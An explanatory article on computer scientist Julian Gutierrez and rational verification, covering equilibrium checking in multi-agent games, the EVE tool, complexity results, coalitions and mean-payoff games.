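# Julian Gutierrez on rational verification and multi-agent AI systems

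## Julian Gutierrez and the question of how self-interested agents will behave

Julian Gutierrez is a computer scientist at the University of Sussex whose work combines logic, game theory and the automatic checking of computer systems. With Michael Wooldridge of Oxford and several other colleagues, he developed rational verification, a way of working out how a multi-agent system will behave. An agent here is a program that pursues a goal on someone's behalf, such as a trading program or the controller of a self-driving car, and a multi-agent system is a set of agents whose actions affect one another. Rational verification checks whether a property, such as two robots never colliding, holds when every agent pursues its own goal as well as it can, given what the others are doing.

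Gutierrez took his doctorate at Edinburgh, in 2011 according to his former Oxford homepage, *Julian Gutierrez*. His papers from those years concern logics and games for concurrency, in which parts of a system run at the same time. He then held postdoctoral posts at Cambridge and Oxford. He was Departmental Lecturer at Oxford from 2015 to 2020 and a faculty member at Monash University in Australia from 2020 to 2024 (Kossowska 2025, *Sussex AI seminar*), before he moved to Sussex. He is Senior Lecturer in Computer Science and AI there, according to the staff page of the university's *Foundations of Software Systems (FoSS)* group; pages at Oxford and Monash that still place him at Monash are out of date. At Oxford he worked in Wooldridge's group on RACE, a project funded by a €2 million European Research Council grant that Wooldridge held from 2012 to 2017 (Academia Europaea, *Michael Wooldridge*).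 It aimed to produce a practical tool for checking systems whose components behave selfishly and strategically, according to the summary on CORDIS, the European Union's research database.

RACE also supported two of Gutierrez's most frequent co-authors, Paul Harrenstein and Giuseppe Perelli, according to the funding note in Gutierrez, Harrenstein and colleagues' *Expressiveness and Nash equilibrium in iterated Boolean games*. Harrenstein helped to build the early game models, and Perelli, later at Sapienza University of Rome, has worked mainly on algorithms and their computational complexity. Muhammad Najib wrote his Oxford thesis under Gutierrez and Wooldridge and now teaches the subject. Thomas Steeples and Lewis Hammond are also former students. Steeples worked on games with average rewards and on coalitions, and Hammond worked on probabilistic systems and learning agents, and later on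 AI safety. Gutierrez's recent work includes robotics. His University of Sussex publication list includes NEUSIS (2025), a system for drone search missions that combines neural networks with symbolic reasoning. It also includes a 2026 paper on solving parity games, the graph games on which the group's checking algorithm relies.

### Correctness when agents have different owners

Rational verification grew out of model checking, which dates from 1981 and is the most successful automatic method for showing that a system does what its designer intends. An engineer builds a finite model of the system, a graph whose nodes are states and arrows are the steps the system can take. Each infinite path through the graph, called a run, is one possible history of the system. The engineer then writes the requirement as a formula, and the model checker checks whether every run satisfies it. If a run does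 not, most checkers return it as a counterexample.

The formulas must be able to express time, and Amir Pnueli proposed linear temporal logic (LTL) for this purpose in 1977. It adds a few operators to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not": X φ means that φ holds in the next state, F φ that it holds eventually, G φ that it holds always, and φ U ψ that φ holds until ψ does. The requirement that a system never crashes is written G ¬crash. Operators can also be combined. GF φ, which will be important below, means that at every moment φ holds then or later, so φ holds infinitely often.

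All this assumes one designer with one requirement. Wooldridge, Gutierrez and colleagues (2016) argued in *Rational Verification* that this assumption fails for multi-agent systems, because the agents act for different owners whose goals may be incompatible. They consider it legitimate to treat such a system as a set of programs with choices and run an ordinary model checker on it. But the check then covers histories that will never occur, because some agent would have to act against its own interest to produce them. Their example is eBay, where auctions have a fixed deadline and many bidders respond by sniping, which means waiting until the last possible moment to bid. A model of the auction software alone allows both early and late bidding, and only the bidders' preferences explain why so many of them wait.

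From this they concluded that each agent has its own specification, and that "there is no single standard of correctness" for the system as a whole. Taken literally, the second claim goes a little too far, because the questions they went on to define still take a formula φ as input, and that formula is somebody's standard for the whole system, perhaps a regulator's or a platform owner's. Rational verification differs from model checking in that it applies this standard only to the runs that rational agents could produce, rather than to all runs.

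Restricting verification to rational runs gives a weaker guarantee, because a property can hold on every rational run and still fail on others, and one faulty or malicious agent can void the guarantee. But allowing for every possible behaviour can be too cautious to be useful. Brice (2025), in *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games*, a doctoral thesis from Brussels, points out that if the designer of a self-driving car had to allow for everything other drivers might do, including a worldwide conspiracy to kill the passenger, the best strategy would be to leave the car locked in the garage.

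### Games, strategies and equilibria

Gutierrez and his co-authors make "rational" precise by modelling the system as a concurrent game. The game has a set of agents, a finite set of states with one starting state, the actions available to each agent in each state, and a transition function. In every round, all agents choose their actions at the same time, and the transition function determines the next state from the current state and those actions. Labels on the states show which basic facts are true there, and each agent *i* has a goal γᵢ, an LTL formula over those facts.

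A strategy is a rule that gives an agent's next action after every possible history. Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues (2020), in *Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis*, represent a strategy as a finite-memory machine that takes in everyone's actions from the last round, updates its memory and outputs an action. With such a machine, an agent can achieve any LTL goal that it could achieve with perfect recall of the past. The strategies are deterministic, so a profile σ (one strategy per agent) produces exactly one run, ρ(σ).

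An agent prefers any run that satisfies its goal to any run that does not, and is otherwise indifferent. A Nash equilibrium is a strategy profile from which no agent gains by deviating alone. Given these preferences, a profile σ is a Nash equilibrium if, for every agent *i*, either the run ρ(σ) satisfies *i*'s goal γᵢ, or *i* could not satisfy γᵢ by switching to another strategy while the other agents keep theirs.

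With NE(*M*) for the set of all Nash equilibria of a system *M*, the main questions are these:

- E-NASH: does ρ(σ) satisfy φ for at least one σ in NE(*M*)?
- A-NASH: does ρ(σ) satisfy φ for every σ in NE(*M*)?
- Non-emptiness: does NE(*M*) contain anything at all?

The answer to A-NASH for φ is "yes" exactly when the answer to E-NASH for ¬φ is "no", and non-emptiness is E-NASH for the formula "true". All three problems require a lot of computation, and the group has written a tool, EVE, that solves them.

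Gutierrez and colleagues accept that it is legitimate to ask why they use Nash equilibrium rather than another notion of rational play, and they defend the choice only as a natural starting point. An auction in Gutierrez, Harrenstein and Wooldridge (2014), *Iterated Boolean Games*, shows a weakness of Nash equilibrium. Two bidders compete for an item, and in one equilibrium the bidder with the lower limit gets it for nothing by threatening to bid forever if the rival bids in the first round. Carrying out the threat could leave the item unsold, but Nash equilibrium requires only that the rival would not gain by defying the threat, even if the threat is not believable. Stricter notions, such as subgame-perfect equilibrium, exclude such bluffs by requiring the strategies to remain an equilibrium after every possible history.

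That paper's model, the iterated Boolean game, is the simplest concurrent game in common use. Each agent has some true/false variables that only it can set. In every round all agents set their variables at once, and play goes on forever. Each agent has an LTL goal, which the resulting sequence of truth values either satisfies or does not. Gutierrez, Harrenstein and Wooldridge later described the model as rather abstract, and in *From Model Checking to Equilibrium Checking* (2017) they moved to Reactive Modules, a modelling language that practical model checkers already used. Still, few models are better than the Boolean game for seeing how equilibria behave.

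### Two agents at a crossing

Suppose that two agents share a crossing with room for one. In each round agent 1 sets a variable *p*, where true means "go" and false means "wait", and agent 2 does the same with *q*. If both go, they collide. Each wants to cross alone infinitely often:

γ₁ = GF(*p* ∧ ¬*q*)  γ₂ = GF(*q* ∧ ¬*p*)

This is the first example in Gutierrez and colleagues' paper on iterated Boolean games, with true and false swapped for agent 2's variable.

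If the agents take turns, with agent 1 going in the first round, agent 2 in the second, and so on, both goals hold on the resulting run. An agent whose goal is already met cannot gain by deviating, so turn-taking is a Nash equilibrium.

If both agents go in every round, they collide forever and neither achieves its goal. Agent 1 can't do better by changing its strategy alone, because agent 2's strategy sets *q* to true in every round whatever agent 1 does, so *p* ∧ ¬*q* never comes true. If agent 1 waits, it only lets agent 2 through. The same reasoning applies to agent 2, so permanent collision is also a Nash equilibrium.

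For the property "someone crosses alone infinitely often", the answer to E-NASH is "yes" because turn-taking is an equilibrium, but the answer to A-NASH is "no" because permanent collision is one too. Rational play therefore permits the good outcome without guaranteeing it, and nothing in the definition favours one equilibrium over the other. Peer-to-peer file sharing has the same structure in Wooldridge and colleagues' case study. Each of two peers can download only while the other uploads. In one equilibrium both get their downloads, and in another both try to download all the time and neither ever succeeds.

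Many profiles fail the test. If both agents alternate between going and waiting but both start with "go", they collide every other round, and agent 1 could achieve its goal by shifting its pattern one round. But different strategies can produce the same run and pass the test. Suppose that each agent follows the same pattern until the other departs from it, and then goes in every round. An agent that deviates may cross alone once, in the round before the other reacts, but never again. Since its goal requires infinitely many crossings, it gains nothing by deviating.

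The same threat works for any run that eventually repeats itself. Gutierrez and colleagues prove that if any run satisfies an LTL formula, so does one that eventually repeats. So in the crossing game, E-NASH gives the same answer as a model checker looking for any run with the property. Assuming the agents are rational excludes nothing, because each can always block the other.

With a small change to the goals, rational verification gives a different answer from model checking. Suppose agent 1's only goal is GF *p*, to go infinitely often, whether or not agent 2 goes with it. Agent 2 can no longer prevent this. The model still has runs in which agent 1 eventually waits forever, so a model checker rejects the claim that agent 1 goes infinitely often. None of these runs comes from an equilibrium, so A-NASH accepts the claim. How much rational verification adds to model checking therefore depends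 on what the agents can do to one another.

Physical layout can also determine how self-interested agents behave. Gutierrez and colleagues place two robots on a four-by-four grid with obstacles. Each must reach the corner opposite its own, and neither may stand still. In one layout, only one robot has a pair of free squares where it can step back and forth until the other has passed, and no equilibrium gets both robots to their corners without a crash. In a second layout, both robots have such a pair, and a safe equilibrium exists. Gutierrez and colleagues argue for automating the check because this takes some thought to see even on sixteen squares.

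### When no equilibrium exists

A positive answer to A-NASH can be misleading, because the claim that φ holds in every equilibrium is trivially true when a game has no equilibria.

Games without equilibria are easy to construct. In a version of the crossing example where only the first round matters, agent 1 wants to make the same choice as agent 2, and agent 2 wants to make the opposite one. Whatever they choose, one of them loses and would have won by choosing differently, so NE(*M*) is empty. The answer to A-NASH is then "yes" both for "the agents collide in the first round" and for "the agents do not collide in the first round". Anyone who took the second answer as a safety guarantee would be misled. Wooldridge and colleagues call systems of this kind "inherently unstable", since for any set of choices some agent would have preferred to choose differently.

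A "yes" from A-NASH is therefore informative only if non-emptiness also returns "yes". Running E-NASH on the same property works just as well, because if E-NASH returns "no" and A-NASH returns "yes", there is no equilibrium. The existence question also matters beyond this check, because Gao, Gutierrez and Wooldridge, in *Iterated Boolean Games for Rational Verification*, reduce rational verification as a whole to asking whether an iterated Boolean game has a Nash equilibrium.

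The trap depends partly on the rule that agents cannot choose at random. If both agents in the one-round example toss a fair coin, neither can improve its odds by changing strategy, so this is an equilibrium. Najib (2019), in *Rational Verification in Multi-Agent Systems*, justifies excluding random strategies on the grounds that John Nash's theorem of 1951 guarantees an equilibrium once agents may randomise, which would make some of the questions trivial. The theorem covers games with finitely many strategies, so this argument is more convincing for a single round than for play that never ends.

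Brice meets the same difficulty in a related problem, also called rational verification. *On the Complexity of Rational Verification* (Gutierrez and Wooldridge, 2022) lets every agent choose freely and checks the equilibria among all of them. Brice instead fixes the strategy of one agent, the Leader, and asks whether it secures a given result against every rational response by the others. A strategy therefore passes if no rational response to it exists, which Brice calls the "temptation of chaos". In one example from Brice's thesis, the Leader's payoff is always 0, yet the check confirms that it exceeds 1 because the other agents have no subgame-perfect equilibrium.

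Brice fixes this by testing the strategy against responses that are as rational as possible. An agent may fall short of its best payoff by some margin ε, and the check uses the smallest ε for which a response exists. In the example that margin is 1, and the claim that the Leader gets more than 1 then correctly fails the check. The fix requires payoffs that come in degrees. An LTL goal either holds or fails, so an agent with such a goal cannot fall short by a small margin, and the games above still need the separate check for non-emptiness.

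## How equilibria are checked and what it costs

In a game that never ends, each agent has infinitely many strategies, so no program can test for a Nash equilibrium by trying every deviation. The threat in the crossing example, to permanently block any agent that deviates, offers a way around this.

### Punishing a deviation

In *Expressiveness and Complexity Results for Strategic Reasoning* (2015), Gutierrez, Harrenstein and Wooldridge turned this threat into a general test for whether some Nash equilibrium produces a given run of the system. Agents whose goals hold on the run have no reason to deviate, so the test concerns only those whose goals fail. An equilibrium produces the run if and only if, for each of those agents, all the other agents acting together could still make its goal fail after any deviation. The idea comes from the folk theorems about repeated games, in which the threat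 of later punishment sustains arrangements that nobody would keep to in a single round.

The test assumes that a deviation by one agent can be traced to that agent alone, because the others must know whom to punish. These agents must also remember the play so far, since a goal such as "visit A and later B" may already be half achieved. Gutierrez and colleagues summarize this as "Nash equilibrium = Punishability + Memory".

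Punishing an agent amounts to winning a game against it, so a logic of winning strategies can describe equilibria. The logic they use is alternating-time temporal logic (ATL\*). Its characteristic expression ⟨⟨C⟩⟩φ means that the agents in group C have strategies that secure φ whatever everyone else does. Many researchers had assumed that winning strategies were no help with equilibria among several agents, and had built stronger logics such as Strategy Logic, in which some basic questions have no algorithm at all. For games in which the agents move one at a time, one line is enough to express that an equilibrium exists:

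E ⋀ⱼ (¬γⱼ → G ⟨⟨Ag−j⟩⟩ ¬γⱼ)

Here E means "there is a run", ⋀ⱼ means "for every agent j", and Ag−j is the group of all agents except j. The formula holds if there is a run on which, for every agent whose goal fails, the other agents can still make that goal fail from every point on the run. Each goal is evaluated from the start of play, so the formula depends on memory of earlier moves.

The result is narrower when agents move simultaneously. ATL\* is then sufficient for asking whether some game with the given goals has an equilibrium. It is sufficient for checking one particular game only if that game has a "deterministic past", meaning that just one joint action leads into each state, so everyone's last actions can be determined from the current state. The result also does not provide a practical tool, because it relies on a translation whose output can grow faster than any fixed tower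 of exponentials.

### The algorithm

The algorithm in Gutierrez and colleagues' *Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis* applies the punishment test. It first turns each agent's LTL goal into an automaton, a machine that reads a run state by state. Each state of the automaton has a number, and a run satisfies the goal exactly when the smallest number that recurs forever is even. The algorithm then joins the automata to the system in one large graph, where each node combines a system state with the current state of every automaton. The result is a parity game with many players.

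In the new game, the agents have the same actions as before, and therefore the same strategies, and the Nash equilibria are exactly the same. But the automata now record the relevant history. Only the numbers that recur forever matter, so a punishment that works from a given node works there regardless of what happened earlier.

Next the algorithm guesses which agents achieve their goals. It goes through every possible set of winners W, and for each one it treats the remaining agents as losers and does the following:

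1. For each loser *j*, it computes the punishment region: all nodes from which the other agents can make *j*'s goal fail. It does this by solving a two-sided parity game in which the others choose their joint action first and *j* then replies.
2. It deletes every node that lies outside some loser's punishment region.
3. It deletes every joint action that gives a loser an escape, meaning that the loser could reach a node outside its region by changing only its own part of the action.
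4. It searches what remains for a path on which all the agents in W achieve their goals and the property φ holds.

If the search succeeds for any W, the answer to E-NASH is "yes". The algorithm can then construct the strategies, in which every agent follows the path it found and, if agent *j* deviates, the others switch permanently to punishing *j*. For A-NASH, the algorithm runs the same search with ¬φ, so a "no" comes with a counterexample.

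In the crossing game, the graph only has to record what happened in the last round. Agent 1's number is 0 after a round in which it crossed alone and 1 after any other round, and agent 2's numbers work the same way. Suppose W is empty, so that both agents are losers. Agent 2 can punish agent 1 from any node by going in every round, because agent 1 then never crosses alone again and its 0 stops recurring. Agent 1 can do the same to agent 2. Both punishment regions therefore cover the whole graph, and the algorithm deletes nothing. Since there are no winners, the search accepts any path that satisfies φ. If φ is G(*p* ∧ *q*), "both go in every round", it finds the path on which the agents collide in every round. The strategies are simple because each agent punishes a deviation by continuing to go in every round.

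The same search would accept turn-taking, where both agents assumed to lose actually achieve their goals, because step 4 doesn't check that they fail. This is harmless, since agents who achieve their goals have no reason to deviate.

Deletion matters when agent 1's goal is just GF *p*, to go infinitely often. Agent 2 cannot prevent that from any node, so agent 1's punishment region is empty, and the whole graph is deleted for any guess that makes agent 1 a loser. The only guesses left have agent 1 among the winners, so the search accepts only paths on which agent 1 goes infinitely often.

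The order of moves in step 1 lets the algorithm detect when a game has no equilibrium. Consider a one-round game where agent 1 wants to match agent 2's choice and agent 2 wants to differ. Whichever agent chooses second can achieve its goal, so neither can be punished. An equilibrium would therefore have to satisfy both goals, but no path can because they are opposites.

### EVE and its rivals

Gutierrez, Najib, Perelli and Wooldridge implemented the algorithm in a Python program, the Equilibrium Verification Environment (EVE). Its predecessor EAGLE, which Toumi, Gutierrez and Wooldridge published in 2015, solved the easier problem of checking whether a given strategy profile was a Nash equilibrium, for goals in the branching-time logic CTL.

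The user describes a system to EVE in the Simple Reactive Modules Language. Each agent is a module that controls some true/false variables and has a list of rules, each with a condition and an update to the variables. When several rules apply at once, the agent chooses among them. An agent at the crossing would need only two rules, both always available, one setting *p* to true and the other setting it to false. The user adds an LTL goal for each module and, if required, a property to check. EVE returns "yes" or "no" for non-emptiness, E-NASH and A-NASH. When it finds that an equilibrium exists, it also lists a set of winners, and it can construct the agents' strategies.

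Gutierrez and colleagues compared EVE with two other tools, PRALINE and MCMAS, on two protocols from distributed computing. In the gossip protocol, several servers hold copies of the same data, and each either serves clients or exchanges updates with the others. Every server's goal is to exchange updates infinitely often. EVE confirmed that in every equilibrium at least one server also serves clients infinitely often. The table shows how many seconds each tool took on an E-NASH question about this protocol, with a limit of two hours.

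| Agents | States | Transitions | EVE | PRALINE | MCMAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 9 | 0.24 | 1.71 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 8 | 27 | 0.43 | 26.74 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 16 | 81 | 3.51 | 547.97 | 3,257.56 |
| 5 | 32 | 243 | 35.80 | over limit | over limit |
| 6 | 64 | 729 | 633.68 | over limit | over limit |
| 7 | 128 | 2,187 | over limit | over limit | over limit |

These figures somewhat overstate EVE's advantage. The other tools do not support E-NASH directly, so the experimenters had to give them a larger game with two extra agents. Those two play the matching game described above whenever φ fails, so the larger game has an equilibrium only if the original has one in which φ holds. The gap is smaller for non-emptiness. With seven agents in the gossip protocol, EVE took 203 seconds and PRALINE took 5,156, while MCMAS timed out with only five agents.

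The other test system was a voting protocol in which agents decide who may read or write a shared data item. EVE handled eight agents, with 9 states and 1,280 transitions, and answered each of the three questions in under 13 minutes. PRALINE handled at most seven agents on non-emptiness, and MCMAS at most five. So EVE was clearly the best of the three on all but the smallest systems. But EVE took 78 minutes to check non-emptiness alone on its largest gossip model, which had eight agents and 256 states, a tiny number by the standards of ordinary model checking.

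### Equivalent systems with different equilibria

Model checkers handle large systems partly by first merging states that behave alike. This is safe because the smaller model is bisimilar to the original, and bisimilar systems satisfy the same LTL formulas. Two systems are bisimilar if their states can be paired, starting with the initial states, so that the same facts are true in paired states and taking the same joint action in both always leads to states that are also paired.

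In *Nash Equilibrium and Bisimulation Invariance* (2018), Gutierrez, Harrenstein and colleagues showed that bisimilar systems can have different Nash equilibria. In their example, agent 1 wants *p* to hold at some point, agent 2 wants the same for *q*, and agent 3 wants neither ever to hold. The original system has a Nash equilibrium and contains two states from which play continues in exactly the same way. Merging those states, as virtually every model checker would, gives a bisimilar system with no equilibrium.

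This happens when strategies depend on the history of states, which is the usual assumption in computer science. The merged system has the same actions, facts and goals as the original, so merging can only remove information. An agent could learn something about earlier play from the separate states, and without that information the agents may no longer know whom to punish. This difference between the systems also explains why ATL\* needed games with a deterministic past, since an ATL\* formula has the same truth value in bisimilar systems and so cannot express a property on which they differ.

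The problem also affects stricter notions than Nash equilibrium, such as subgame-perfect equilibrium. It does not arise in iterated Boolean games like the crossing, or in some other games with two agents. Where it does arise, it rules out merging states, and an engineer can no longer replace one component with an equivalent one and assume that the system's equilibria keep their properties.

The solution is to base strategies on something that bisimilar systems share. Their states may differ, but they have the same possible sequences of joint actions and the same possible sequences of facts. Gutierrez and colleagues prove that if strategies depend on the history of joint actions, or on the history of which facts were true, then two bisimilar systems either both have an equilibrium or both lack one.

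EVE's strategies depend on joint actions, so it gives the same answers for bisimilar systems. When Gutierrez and colleagues ran all three tools on the three-agent example, EVE found an equilibrium in both versions. PRALINE and MCMAS found none in the merged version, which is correct if strategies depend on states, as both tools assume. EVE assumes that every agent sees every other agent's actions, so a positive answer from it could be misleading for a real system in which agents see only the resulting states.

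### What the check costs

E-NASH is 2EXPTIME-complete when the goals and the property are written in LTL. The algorithm above runs in doubly exponential time, and no algorithm can avoid that in the worst case. LTL model checking needs only polynomial space, so it takes at most exponential time.

The blow-up arises in the first step, when the algorithm turns goals into automata. For a goal of length *m*, the automaton can have on the order of 2^(2^*m*) states, which is more than four billion for *m* = 5. A model checker avoids this because it only has to find one bad run. It can use a nondeterministic automaton, which in effect guesses how the run will continue and is only exponentially large. Punishers cannot rely on such guesses because the agent they are punishing helps decide how the run continues. They need a deterministic automaton, which adds the second exponential.

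The running time grows polynomially with the number of states in the system and exponentially with the number of agents, both more slowly than it grows with the length of the goals. Long goals are therefore the main obstacle, while short ones may be quick to check. For example, each agent's goal at the crossing needs an automaton with only two states.

In the example of two robots on a grid, EVE's average time to check for a crash-free equilibrium rose from 1.57 seconds on a four-by-four grid to 22.51 seconds on a five-by-five one. The larger grid needs an extra bit for each coordinate, which lengthens the formula for "no crash". Gutierrez and colleagues attribute the increase to the time EVE spent turning that formula into an automaton.

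Some problems solvable in doubly exponential time provably cannot be solved in singly exponential time, and E-NASH is at least as hard as any of them. The lower bound therefore does not depend on any unproved conjecture.

The remaining way to lower the cost is to restrict what the formulas can express. Gutierrez and Wooldridge, with Najib and Perelli, studied goals in GR(1), the fragment of LTL whose formulas have the form

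(GF ψ₁ ∧ … ∧ GF ψₘ) → (GF φ₁ ∧ … ∧ GF φₙ)

where the ψs and φs contain no temporal operators. A typical example is "if requests keep coming, grants keep coming". They obtained these costs for E-NASH:

| Agents' goals | Property to check | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| LTL | LTL | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| GR(1) | LTL | PSPACE-complete (polynomial space) |
| GR(1) | GR(1) | polynomial time for any fixed number of agents |

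Whether a GR(1) goal holds depends only on which facts recur forever. This can be read from the system's own states, so the punishment regions can be computed without the huge automata. If the property is in LTL, the final search is much like ordinary model checking, which is why it takes polynomial space. The saving is very large, but these bounds are in terms of the number of states in the full graph, which can be exponentially larger than a description in a modelling language.

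The crossing goals are already in GR(1), with nothing to the left of the arrow. The property "the agents never collide" can't be expressed in GR(1) as it stands, because a single collision violates it, and events that happen only finitely often don't affect whether a GR(1) formula is true. An engineer can add a variable that becomes true at the first collision and stays true. The property can then be written in GR(1) as "the variable is false infinitely often". The same method works for a robot's goal of eventually reaching a corner.

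Some of Gutierrez's recent work is on the parity games themselves. *Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis* lists as an open question whether they can be solved in polynomial time. The best algorithms known then took quasi-polynomial time, which is slightly longer than polynomial time. *Attractors Is All You Need* (2025) announces a polynomial-time algorithm. Even if the algorithm is correct, E-NASH with LTL goals stays doubly exponential, because the parity game to be solved is already doubly exponential in size.

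The University of Sussex publication list includes two papers Gutierrez co-wrote on solving parity games, *A Matrix-Based Approach to Parity Games* (2023), with Aggarwal and others, and *No-Opponent-Cycle Propagators for Solving Parity Games* (May 2026), with Hernandez, Garcia and Tack. The later title suggests that the paper uses constraint programming, in which a propagator is a routine that discards choices that cannot be part of any solution. A fixed choice of moves wins a parity game exactly when no cycle the opponent can still reach has a smallest number that favours the opponent. A propagator can discard moves that would complete such a cycle. A faster solver would help EVE compute punishment regions, but in EVE's tests the bottleneck was translating into a parity game.

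## Other assumptions about agents: coalitions, average rewards, chance and hidden information

The basic model assumes that each agent acts alone, that its goal either holds or fails, that nothing happens by chance, and that everyone sees everyone else's actions. Gutierrez and his co-authors have dropped each of these assumptions. Allowing coalitions leaves the problem's worst-case complexity unchanged, and using average rewards lowers it. Some forms of chance and hidden information make the problem undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer every case.

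### Agents that can make agreements

Permanent collision at the crossing is a Nash equilibrium only because the definition considers deviations by one agent at a time. *Cooperative Concurrent Games* (Gutierrez, Kowara and colleagues, 2023) allows agents to make binding agreements. It assumes that some outside mechanism, which it does not model, enforces these agreements, as contracts do among people.

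They replace Nash equilibrium with the core, a standard notion of stability from cooperative game theory. A coalition C, which can be any non-empty group of agents, has a beneficial deviation from a strategy profile σ if two conditions hold:

- the goal of every member of C fails on the run ρ(σ);
- the members have a joint strategy that achieves all their goals, whatever the agents outside C do.

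The core is the set of profiles from which no coalition has a beneficial deviation. E-CORE is the problem of deciding whether a property holds for some profile in the core, and A-CORE is the problem of deciding whether it holds for all of them.

Permanent collision is not in the core, because both agents lose and taking turns would satisfy both. The same argument excludes every other profile in which both lose. The answer to A-CORE for "someone crosses alone infinitely often" is therefore "yes", whereas the answer to A-NASH was "no". More generally, if a coalition can guarantee all its members' goals, every profile in the core satisfies the goal of at least one member.

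A profile in the core may satisfy only one agent. Suppose that agent 1 goes in odd rounds and waits in even ones, while agent 2 always waits. Agent 2 never crosses, but the profile is in the core because agent 1 already achieves its goal and won't join a deviation, and agent 2 cannot guarantee itself a crossing alone, since agent 1 could respond by going in every round. The profile is not a Nash equilibrium, because agent 2 could cross in the even rounds if agent 1's strategy stayed fixed. So the core excludes some equilibria and includes some profiles that are not equilibria. Profiles in the core can also involve collisions, as long as one agent keeps crossing alone in between.

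With LTL goals the core is never empty, so a "yes" from A-CORE, unlike one from A-NASH, cannot be trivially true. One can find a member of the core by starting from any profile and letting a coalition make a beneficial deviation. Its members' goals are now guaranteed, so they have no reason to change again. Any coalition that deviates later consists of other agents, whose goals then become guaranteed too. There are finitely many agents, so the process stops at a profile in the core.

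For two or more agents, E-CORE and A-CORE are 2EXPTIME-complete, like the corresponding questions about Nash equilibria. An ATL\* formula expresses E-CORE:

⋁_W ( E(φ ∧ ⋀_{i∈W} γᵢ ∧ ⋀_{j∉W} ¬γⱼ) ∧ ⋀_L ¬⟨⟨L⟩⟩ ⋀_{j∈L} γⱼ )

Here W ranges over the possible sets of winners and L over the non-empty groups of losers. The formula requires that some run satisfies φ and the goals of exactly the agents in W, and that no group of losers could have forced all its own goals. Coalitions deviate from the start of play, so the formula needs no record of earlier moves. Bisimilar systems therefore give the same answers, so an engineer can safely merge equivalent states. Existing model checkers such as MCMAS can also check the formula.

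One objection to this definition is that the outsiders may have to sacrifice their own goals to stop a deviation, so Gutierrez and colleagues also define a strong core. Under this definition, a deviation has to succeed both when the outsiders do not react and against every reaction that leaves all the original winners winning. Agent 2 can then deviate successfully from the unfair profile above by going until it has crossed alone once, waiting until agent 1 has crossed alone once, and repeating. Agent 1 could still block this, but only by giving up its own crossings. However, if agent 1 goes in every round from the beginning, no deviation by agent 2 works.

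The strong core also lacks some of the core's advantages. It is never empty with two or three agents, but a computer search found a four-agent game where it is empty. The upper bound for E-CORE rises to triply exponential time.

### Goals that come in degrees

An LTL goal cannot express that an agent would like to cross more often, or that it would rather wait than collide. Mean-payoff games can. Each state carries an integer reward for each agent, and every agent tries to maximise its long-run average. For a sequence of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂, … this is

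mp(r) = lim inf_{n→∞} (1/n)(r₀ + r₁ + … + rₙ₋₁)

The lower limit, lim inf, gives a value even when the running average never settles.

Suppose an agent at the crossing earns 1 for crossing alone, 0 for waiting and −1 for colliding. Taking turns gives each agent an average of ½. Colliding in every round gives each −1 and is no longer a Nash equilibrium, since either agent could get 0 by waiting forever. But waiting forever is now a bad equilibrium if each agent threatens to go in every round once the other moves. An agent that moves gains only one crossing, which does not change its long-run average.

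Checking such games is computationally easier than checking games with LTL goals. Gutierrez, Najib, Perelli and Wooldridge showed that E-NASH is PSPACE-complete if the property is in LTL and NP-complete if it is in GR(1). The states already carry the rewards, so the algorithm does not have to turn the agents' goals into huge automata. It computes a punishment value for each agent at each state, which is the lowest average reward the other agents can hold that agent to from there. A run comes from an equilibrium if every agent's average is at least its punishment value at every state it could reach by deviating. At the crossing, that value is 0 in every state.

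The same paper considers outcomes that maximise either the agents' total payoff or the payoff of the worst-off agent. Finding them is also PSPACE-complete or NP-complete. At the crossing, maximising the worst-off agent's payoff gives equal shares, which neither Nash equilibrium nor the core guarantees.

### Faster algorithms for punishment

To compute punishment values, the algorithm solves two-player mean-payoff games, in which one player tries to minimise the average and the other to maximise it. The corresponding decision problem is in both NP and co-NP, so there is a short proof of the answer whether it is yes or no. But the only fastest known algorithms that Dorfman and Zwick (2026) list in *Strategy recovery for Mean-Payoff Games is as hard as solving them* are randomised subexponential ones and others whose running time grows with the magnitude of the rewards. Gutierrez and Wooldridge's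 paper had stated that quasi-polynomial algorithms already existed because mean-payoff games reduce to parity games, but the known reduction is from parity games to mean-payoff games.

Quasi-polynomial algorithms appeared in October 2026. Soleymani and Farina (2026), in *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions*, use the fact that the values of a suitably discounted game are a fixed point, meaning that looking one move ahead from them gives the same values back. Their algorithm keeps a box that contains this point. In each round, it finds which of the two opposite faces in each coordinate it can safely move inwards, shrinking every side by an eighth. For d coordinates and precision ε, the running time is log(1/ε)^O(log² d). OpenAI released its own algorithms at the same time, and the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists them under mean-payoff, stochastic and parity games. Neither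 result gives a polynomial-time algorithm, as *Set-defined graph classes* (2026) points out.

These algorithms speed up the punishment step, but E-NASH stays in the same complexity classes. With an LTL property, the problem includes ordinary LTL model checking, which is PSPACE-complete even with nobody to punish. With a GR(1) property, an NP algorithm could already guess the punishing strategies and check them in polynomial time. The remaining difficulty is finding one run that gives every agent enough reward.

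A tool that reports the agents' strategies as well as a "yes" must do more computation. Dorfman and Zwick proved that, even when all the values are known, finding optimal strategies is as hard as solving the game from scratch, up to polynomial factors.

### Coalitions with average rewards

With average rewards, a coalition has a beneficial deviation if it can guarantee every member a strictly higher average than before. For one or two agents the core is still never empty, but Gutierrez and colleagues give a game with three agents where it is. Play starts in a state that pays everyone −1 and can move permanently to one of three others:

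| State | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Y | 1 | 0 | 2 |

If the plan is to go to R, agents 2 and 3 both gain by forcing B instead. If the plan is to go to B, agents 1 and 3 gain by forcing Y, and if it is to go to Y, agents 1 and 2 gain by forcing R. Staying at the start is worse for everyone, so no profile is stable.

Gutierrez, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Characterising and Verifying the Core in Concurrent Multi-Player Mean-Payoff Games (Full Version)*, found exactly when this happens. The payoffs that a coalition can guarantee its members form a finite union of polyhedra, each defined by linear inequalities. The coalition can improve on its current payoffs exactly when they lie strictly inside one of these polyhedra. To be stable, payoffs must therefore meet or exceed at least one bound of each polyhedron of every coalition. The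 core is non-empty if and only if the agents can together achieve payoffs that meet this condition.

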